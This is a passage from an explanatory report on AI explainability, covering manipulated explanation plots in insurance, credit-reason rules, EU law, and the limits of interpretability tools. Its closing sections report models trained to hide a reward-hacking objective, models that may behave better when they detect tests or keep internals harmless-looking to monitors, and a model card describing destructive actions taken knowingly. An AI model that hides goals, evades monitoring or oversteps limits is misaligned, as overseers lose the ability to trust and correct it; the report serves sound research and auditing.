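*The Explainability Illusion* (National Law Review, 2025), a legal commentary, gives the example of a refusal letter that attributes 40% of a decision to credit score, 30% to income ratio, 20% to employment history and 10% to other factors. Such a letter can satisfy a regulator while revealing little about how the model works. The commentary includes no figures on how common this is. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* cites studies of explanation tools in practice, which found that organisations generally put engineers'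 needs first and that the tools largely failed users and affected communities.

### Credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people to the specific principal reasons when a lender refuses them credit. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she fell short of a qualifying score, but it doesn't have to show her the model or explain how each reason affected the result.

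The official commentary on Regulation B also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. For a system that awards points, a lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. It may instead compare her with the average of all applicants. An invented example shows that the two methods can disagree:

| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
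|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Payment history | 15 | 18 | 17 |

The main reason is income in the first comparison and debt in the second, and each is 12 points short. Both explanations are accurate. The choice of reference data can also make gender disappear from a SHAP explanation, but the harm here is small because a lender usually lists several reasons and would probably name both income and debt.

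A points system at least lets the lender see how each factor counted, which a black box doesn't. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, concluded that a lender must give the reasons for a decision even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately. In a footnote, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

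The second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the government's sample form. Lenders cannot tick the closest box if it doesn't state the real reason. For example, if an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law. That reason could mislead even without a surrogate model built to deceive, because low projected income is a plausible and respectable ground for refusing a loan.

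The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance, and it did not question their content or conclusions. It also planned to review whether to reinstate some of them. The duty to give specific reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, but lenders lost the regulator's explicit statement that the duty applies to black-box models and that post-hoc explanations need checking.

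### Insurance

American insurers often have to file their prices with state regulators. Guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in 2022 expects insurers that use certain complex models, those built from many decision trees, to supply a plot for each input variable and a sensible reason for its shape. The usual choice is a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one variable. For each age v on the plot, the insurer changes every customer's recorded age to v, runs the altered records through the model and averages the answers:

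PD(v) = average over all customers of f(age = v, everything else unchanged)

The method changes age while leaving everything else the same, so setting every age to 20 creates 20-year-olds who have held a driving licence for 40 years. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, exploited these unrealistic records, much as Slack and colleagues exploited the artificial cases in LIME and SHAP. Their altered model gives its original answer for any record that looks real and an adjusted answer for any that doesn't.

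To build the detector, they trained a small neural network on the real records and 30 times as many artificial ones. They made each artificial record by taking values from the real data, drawing each one separately. The network therefore couldn't rely on odd values, such as a fractional number of offences, and had to learn which combinations of ordinary values don't occur.

Simple algebra gives the correction. Let λ be the share of altered records at age v that the detector flags as artificial, and ρ the original model's average answer on the rest. For the plot to pass through a chosen target at v, the correction must be

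correction(v) = [target − (1 − λ) · ρ] / λ

Suppose the target is 0.142 claims a year, the model really predicts 0.180 at this age, and the detector flags 75% of the records. The correction is then (0.142 − 0.25 × 0.180) / 0.75, or about 0.129, which would look unremarkable. If the detector flags only 10%, the correction is −0.20, an impossible number of claims. The trick therefore works best when the variable is closely tied to others, because changing it alone then produces many unrealistic records. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections can fall outside the possible range.

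Researchers used 99,918 French car insurance policies to test a method of altering a model to flatten its explanation plots. The model predicted claims from 14 input variables. The driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with how long they had held a licence. According to Huang, in *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you*, the original model's plot for age rose from 0.140 to 0.160, while the altered model's plot was nearly flat at about 0.142. The altered model also flattened the plot for the vehicle's value. On COMPAS, a single model flattened the plots for both age and race.

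The disguise makes the model somewhat less accurate for real customers, because the detector sometimes mistakes them for artificial ones. A stricter detector hides more but changes more real predictions. In a simulation with six weakly correlated variables (pairwise correlation 0.3), the altered model kept 92% of its original predictions on average. In the same simulation, the researchers produced a steeply rising plot for a variable that had no influence on the outcome. Regulators can therefore be shown an effect that doesn't exist, as well as miss a real one.

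Insurers can often lawfully use age to price car insurance, so the French example shows that an insurer could hide an effect, but not that the effect would be illegal. The model also predicted claims, which an insurer would still have to turn into prices. The attack leaves the data untouched but assumes that the regulator can't inspect the code. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, by Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, describes an earlier attack that altered the data, which a regulator who examines the data might notice.

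Xin and colleagues suggest plotting a separate line for each customer instead of only the average. In their test, the full set of lines revealed anomalies after the attack, but a summary showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles largely hid them. They also advise against using these plots to show that a model is fair.

In *When AI Transparency Backfires*, Huang and Hooker recommend checking the model's predictions for real groups of customers, such as age bands. This reveals the manipulation because the altered model still treats real customers much as before. However, it doesn't replace the plot. Younger drivers also differ from older ones in experience and in the cars they drive, so a gap between the groups mixes these effects with that of age. The plot uses artificial customers because it is meant to separate them.

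Huang and Hooker call the result "interpretability arbitrage", in which a company's explanations satisfy its regulators while its decisions stay the same. They don't report any insurer doing this.

An accurate explanation can also fail the customer. Huang imagines a customer who asks why his premium rose by 30% and learns that, according to SHAP, his age added $20 relative to the average for a reference population. He can't use this to lower his risk or judge whether the price is fair. In Huang's *When algorithms set your premium*, a report on a workshop in June 2026, Philip Barlow of the District of Columbia's insurance department observes that insurers can give the statistical reason for a price but not always a rational one.

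Audits of outcomes, rather than explanations, can also give conflicting results depending on the method. Huang reports that standard audit methods flagged none of 34 car insurers in Illinois for using neutral variables as stand-ins for protected traits. Corrected methods flagged all 34, and 16 of them exceeded the threshold for a substantial effect. This evidence is closer to observed practice than any manipulated plot, but it concerns prices and the choice of statistical test, and doesn't show that any insurer misled anyone.

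### Health care

Health care is closer to the cooperative context, because doctors and model developers mostly have no reason to mislead each other. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that explanations fail even there. For example, when a model labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, a heat map may highlight part of the lung, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to fluid, the outline of the heart or a medically meaningless texture. The doctor assumes the model used the same reason she would have, and trusts it more.

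Ghassemi and colleagues recommended that hospitals rely on thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, and not on explanations of single cases. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The researchers still thought explanations could help developers and auditors find faults across many cases.

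Defenders of explainability replied that a model's test accuracy doesn't determine what happens to patients, because doctors decide when to follow the model. *To explain or not to explain?* (Julia Amann and colleagues, 2022) is a case study of software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than human dispatchers did, but in a randomised trial, its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition. Amann and colleagues considered whether the lack of explanations had contributed to this result, and concluded that the need for explanations depends on the setting, the users and how well the system has been validated. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it can't show that explanations would have helped.

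In a randomised experiment in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The biased model's maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned the clinicians, but the 2.3-point improvement from showing the maps was not statistically significant.

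This supports Ghassemi and colleagues' main point, since the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a bad model. It doesn't show that the maps increased trust in the model. The clinicians also worked from written cases online rather than seeing patients.

Decisions about paying for treatment are more adversarial, and human review of them, like an explanation, can be a formality. Huang's workshop report describes a system at the American insurer Cigna that checked claims against coverage rules. Over two months, doctors signed off more than 300,000 denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has disputed press accounts of the system. The case concerns human oversight rather than a false explanation of a model, but a patient told that a doctor had reviewed her claim would reasonably have assumed that the doctor spent more than about a second on it.

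### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people about such decisions when it obtains their data, including "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of a specific decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not.

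On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what people must be told about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be acceptable, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation.

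Because of the word "actually", a surrogate that describes some other procedure would not meet this standard, even if it gave the same answer. A true counterfactual would meet it more easily, but the lender still chooses which one to show. The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The customer may therefore see little, but an official can compare the explanation with the real procedure.

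The right applies only to automated decisions, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The court made this harder in an earlier case, in 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right can apply to credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not to car insurance or to diagnostic systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

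The EU AI Act specifies no explanation method, test of accuracy or minimum fidelity. Its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has delayed them, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators have not yet shown how they will judge an explanation under Article 13.

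### Where explanations helped

Explanations have a better record when people use them to look for faults. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps and other tools suggested that the models relied partly on features such as text markers at the edge of the image, which differed between the hospitals that supplied the X-rays. The models did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers had no stake in the models, and they used a separate test to confirm what the maps suggested.

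Seeing the rule itself has helped people contest decisions more than seeing a summary of it. When the US state of Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, it first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered disclosure, the claimants' experts found serious flaws in the data and statistics, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated the claimants' right to due process. As Edwards and Veale would point out, most people who receive a refusal letter don't have the lawyers and experts these claimants had.

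Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), urging people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of black boxes. She first argued that an explanation that always matched the black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong some of the time, and the people affected can't tell whether their own case is one of those.

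Rudin also argues that a readable model is often as accurate as a black box when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of past offences. On the Florida data, three rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that can draw on more than 130 items of information. Aïvodji and colleagues later adapted CORELS, the program that found these rules, to produce misleading surrogates. Rudin wants the readable rules to make the decisions, whereas a surrogate is only offered as an explanation of another model's decisions. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require companies selling a black box to report the accuracy of a readable alternative.

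The best-known example supporting her view comes from medicine. Researchers predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die found that one of their rule-based models treated asthma as a sign of low risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers rejected a more accurate neural network, partly because they couldn't know what similar patterns it had learned. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model could match the accuracy of the best black boxes on such data, and doctors could find and remove the asthma effect in it.

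Readable models don't guarantee fairness. Rudin's three rules use sex openly, and a rule about postcodes can act as a proxy for race. But people can object to rules they can see. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, about one student in eleven trusted the biased model when shown its actual rules. The case for readable models is strongest for tables of data and much weaker for images or text. For insurance, Xin and colleagues take a position close to Rudin's, and would add explanation tools to a black box only where accuracy is critical and the need for interpretation is fairly low.

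### Has any company been caught?

There is no well-documented public case of a company knowingly giving a regulator a false explanation of a model. Aïvodji, Slack, Lakkaraju, Xin and their colleagues all built the deceptive models or explanations in their studies themselves. *The Explainability Illusion* refers to "recent enforcement actions" that reveal a gap between rules and practice, but doesn't name any.

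The nearest cases differ from fairwashing in important ways. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged, among other things, that the company's AI-based lending had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that its refusal notices did not properly state the reasons. The notices were letters to customers, and nobody established that the company had set out to mislead a regulator.

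Uber's conduct was deliberate, but it didn't involve explaining a model. In 2017, the *New York Times* revealed that the company had used a program called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally, and had shown them a false version of the app with cars that weren't there. Uber defended the program as protection against people who broke its terms of service, then said it would stop using it against officials. Greyball is a real case of software behaving differently for an inspector than for a customer, which the experiments on disguised models only simulate.

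In 2019, customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than their husbands, and the bank's staff couldn't explain why. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised how the bank had handled customers' questions. The poor explanations had made a lawful system look unfair, and the regulator resolved the matter by analysing the system's decisions.

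The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such deception is rare, because outsiders seldom have the records that would prove it. Volkswagen cars with emissions-cheating software had been on the road for years before researchers at West Virginia University tested them outside the laboratory in 2013 and 2014.

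## Do tools that examine a model's internals share these weaknesses?

LIME and SHAP send a model altered inputs and read its outputs, so Slack and colleagues were able to deceive them by controlling the outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal activity, so researchers can test a finding much more strongly by changing that activity and observing how the model's behavior changes.

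Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a group of features they labelled "Texas", suppressed them, and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced California's capital. The researchers also fixed their labels before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust a label to suit the result.

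Looking inside can also reveal differences that don't show in a model's outputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks that learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that could carry out the task had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, argues for examining internals partly because ordinary behavioural safeguards aren't robust to a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

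Researchers still have to find the features before they can test them, and for that they mostly rely on approximations.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in for part of a model's activity, much as a surrogate is a stand-in for a whole model. Its reconstruction error is the share of the variation in the activity that it fails to reproduce:

reconstruction error = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

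Here x is the model's activity on one token, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activity. For Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, the error was at most 0.35.

This measure treats all variation alike, although some of it matters far more to the model's output. Researchers therefore also put the autoencoder's version back into the model and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They score its predictions with a number called the loss, which is lower for better predictions. The "loss recovered" compares the damage with what would happen if they deleted the activity altogether:

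loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with the stand-in) / (loss after deletion − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the stand-in and jumps to 12.0 when the activity is deleted. The loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%. But deleting the activity damages the model so badly that even a poor stand-in looks good by comparison.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported a loss recovered of 98.2% for an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. When the autoencoder's output replaced those activations, however, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues cite the second result in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) as a sign that reconstruction errors are still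 too large.

An average also hides where the errors fall, just as a surrogate's overall fidelity does. Sharkey and colleagues describe evidence that much of an autoencoder's error can be predicted from the original activity, so the autoencoder may keep missing the same kind of structure. Adding features reduces the error, but it takes more computing power and eventually makes the autoencoder useless as an explanation. With one feature for every example in its data, an autoencoder could reproduce all the activity without explaining any of it.

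An autoencoder's features also depend on the text it was trained on, much as SHAP's explanations depend on the choice of reference data. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text usually have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations do. In a study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, replacing the model's internal activity with an autoencoder's version of it cut performance by 10% when the autoencoder had been trained on text for the task, and by 40% when it had been trained on general text. Features can also change when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's known failures.

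A feature with a sensible label can still have gaps. One that responds to words beginning with "e" may stay inactive on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature covers that word. Someone reading a list of active features could therefore make the same mistake as the law students who read the bail rules, since the model may still be using a concept that is missing from the list.

### Circuit tracing

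A circuit has to describe how features affect one another as well as what they stand for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out Anthropic's method for finding circuits, which is to build a second model, called a replacement model, and study that. Models like Claude have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process it. The replacement model keeps the attention layers but replaces the layers of neurons with sparsely active features trained to imitate them.

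They built replacements for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, 30 million features gave an error of 21.7%. The small model's replacement was also run on its own, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them. Errors also build up, because each layer builds on the errors of the layers before it.

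To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They add back whatever it got wrong at each step, as "error nodes", and keep the attention layers doing exactly what they did in the original. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected replacement and the original may use different mechanisms. Similarly, a bail explanation with perfect fidelity can give the wrong reasons.

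The researchers next draw a graph of which features affected which others and remove the minor ones. With their usual settings, this cuts the number of parts about tenfold and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. They treat what remains as a hypothesis to test on the original model, and the tests gave mixed results:

- The graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influenced another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off.
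- When researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical). The two models then drifted apart over later layers.
- In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and tried the change at various layers, then used the layer where it had the most effect.

The last of these gives a team some freedom to find a favourable result. Lindsey and colleagues add that some of their checks can't fail because of how they make the change. They put the most weight on whether the model's answer changes, as when it went from Austin to Sacramento.

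The graphs don't explain why the attention layers move information where they do. When Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to features that respond to text following a "B", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. In another test, a message with scrambled spelling and capitals asked for malicious code, and Haiku refused. The graph showed almost nothing but error nodes for the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Unusual prompts like this are important for safety, and a replacement model trained on more typical text is likely to do badly on them.

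Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In one example, Haiku seemed to choose a rhyming word before it began the line ending in that word. When the researchers changed the planned word, the line changed too. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the replacement model used to build the graphs may have lacked the features needed to detect a plan. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often.

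### Can several explanations fit the same network?

Bordt and colleagues argued that a complicated model's decision usually has no single true reason. Circuits might seem to avoid this problem because they are meant to describe the steps a network really takes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations of a network are identifiable, meaning that the field's own standards pick out only one. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the evidence can determine a single value for it.

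The networks were small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately and answer 1 if either is true.

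The researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then asked what each neuron might be computing. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If anything above 0.3 counts as "on", the neuron detects "at least one", but if the cutoff is 0.7, it detects "both". Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543.

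Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed method for computing XOR and searching the network for places that might carry it out. This approach includes a stricter test, in which researchers swap the supposed intermediate values in the network and check that its output changes exactly as the method predicts. They tried only two methods but found 159 places that passed perfectly, including some for each method. Changing the network's internal activity was therefore not enough to single out one explanation.

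Larger networks had more rival explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. The number fell as networks had to learn more functions at once, at least up to four, which is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

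Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether their methods keep finding the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran this check on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They repeated a standard search for circuits 100 times, each time on a new sample drawn from the same examples. Any two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average, measured as the share of their combined connections that appeared in both. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2. On one task, changing the settings produced a circuit that overlapped with the typical one by less than 9%.

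More data might remove some of this instability, but explanations that are truly non-identifiable would still fit equally well even with unlimited data. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%.

A regulator might not care whether two analysts find identical circuits, provided they draw the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined whether they do, with the EU AI Act in mind, because the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to file documentation of the system's general logic. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published work, and a fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a developer might file.

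Of the 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a few components in the late layers. Disagreement was still 59.4% when the most influential choice, the way of scoring a circuit, was held constant.

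Part of this disagreement arises because the analyses select circuits of different sizes. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 42% for circuits made of randomly chosen connections, so the circuits contain some real information. The study is a single-author preprint about one small model and one task, but it still shows that a developer who ran several reasonable analyses could choose which one to file, as a lender can choose among runs of LIME.

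How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and use whichever is convenient. If a team only wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer, it may not matter which of several circuits it changes. The choice matters if a developer claims that its model refuses a request for a particular reason, because a rival circuit might predict different behaviour on a new request. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will hold more generally.

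### Three illusions

Researchers have also documented "interpretability illusions", convincing findings that turned out to mean something else. Each one led to a new check.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described the first well-known case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model Google released in 2018. A common way to interpret a neuron was to collect the sentences that activated it most strongly and look for a theme. The researchers did this with several datasets and found clear themes, but the same neuron could have quite different themes in different datasets. Each dataset contains only some kinds of sentence, so whichever kind activates the neuron most strongly may look like the neuron's meaning.

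At that time, researchers often studied single neurons and judged the themes by eye. Many now use sparse autoencoders, and they commonly score a label by having a language model use it to predict the feature's activity on text that wasn't used to choose the label. This catches some bad labels, but not all. Ameisen and colleagues could check their arithmetic features against every possible sum, a complete check that few concepts allow, and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling the features from examples of text. One feature that seemed to represent any sum ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

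Steering and similar experiments were meant to provide firmer evidence than labels, but they can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows this for subspace patching, in which researchers copy a network's activity along one direction from one input to another and observe the output.

Imagine that just two numbers inside a network matter here. The first, c, is −1 for some sentences and 1 for others, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, d, would change the output if it moved, but it stays at 0 on all ordinary text. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally, from a sentence with (c, d) = (1, 0) into a sentence with (−1, 0):

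- The diagonal part of the first sentence's activity is (0.5, 0.5), and that of the second is (−0.5, −0.5).
- Replacing one with the other gives (−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1).

Now d is 1, so the output changes, because the experiment has activated a normally inactive pathway. The network uses neither number to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, but the researcher might conclude that it uses the diagonal direction. As with LIME's artificial cases, the result is accurate but concerns a situation that doesn't arise in ordinary use.

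Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that everyone considers sensible, and that the illusions found in practice came from the way the experiments had been set up. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that such a direction is still useful because it lets people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if control is the goal, but the claim that the model itself relies on the direction needs further evidence. Makelov and colleagues gave an example where earlier work on the circuit had already located the information, so the claim didn't rest on the patching result alone.

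The most recent illusion concerns sparse autoencoders. Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps by randomising a network's weights, and in 2025 Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a similar test in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. By the usual automatic score, the resulting features were about as easy to label as those from trained models, and other quality measures were also broadly similar.

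This can happen because even a random network receives real words, and the same word tends to produce similar activity each time it appears. A feature for the word "Friday" can therefore have an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing about Fridays. The experiment shows that a high score for labels can't establish that a feature reflects something the model learned, but it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Repeating the analysis on a random network is an easy check, and steering is another, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to change.

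### Do these tools beat simpler ones?

An imperfect tool can still be worth using if it does something that simpler tools can't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in March 2025 by comparing how well autoencoder features and a linear probe detected harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity using labelled examples.

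The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of message not seen in training. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature was much worse. A classifier using about 20 did well on familiar kinds of message but distinctly worse on new ones. A probe trained on the autoencoder's version of the activity also did worse than one trained on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information. The team decided to give such research lower priority.

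Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, take this as one more disappointment in a long series. They also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts no longer accounted for the behaviour as well. They think the reason is general. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Rudin made a similar argument about explanations of black boxes in 2019.

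However, Lindsey and colleagues didn't need to summarise all of Haiku to show that it used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer Austin. The DeepMind comparison also favoured the probe in one respect, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect and the team already knew it was looking for harmful intent. Autoencoders may be more useful when people don't know what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a feature that distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the official answers in a standard test, so it could help to find errors in those answers.

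The best test so far of searching for a model's hidden problem without knowing what it is also dates from March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting the system's supposed quirks. For example, the system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model did not reveal this aim when asked. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done.

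Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also looked for odd behaviour and searched the training data, which included invented documents describing the quirks. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the result shows that fuller access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from examining the model's internals.

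*AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that examine internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and read its answers. Some tools that worked well when tested separately were of little help to the agent, so people or better agents might get more out of them.

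Neither experiment trained its models to fool tools that read internal activity, but other researchers have shown that a model can learn to keep its internals looking harmless to a monitor.

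## What do frontier developers report about their models' internals, and who can check it?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish a system card with each release that reports on the model's abilities and risks. Most of the evidence comes from tests of behaviour, but some developers also examine the model's internal activity, partly because a model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Slack and colleagues built their disguised models to give different answers to cases that looked artificial, but a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

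### Evidence from internals in recent cards

Anthropic makes the most use of such evidence. It trained a sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in Anthropic's most capable class, on activity about two thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's card, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b*, a summary of another part of the card, an automated program sampled transcripts during training and looked for features linked to deception, distress, awareness of tests and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). An alert from such a program is useful, but the absence of alerts is weaker evidence, because a feature can stay inactive even when its concept is present.

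The card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while it acted, that these actions were transgressive. Transcripts alone could hardly support that claim, because unless the model comments on what it is doing, a reader can't tell whether it mistook the act for something allowed. If Anthropic is right, the behaviour is more worrying than the transcripts suggest.

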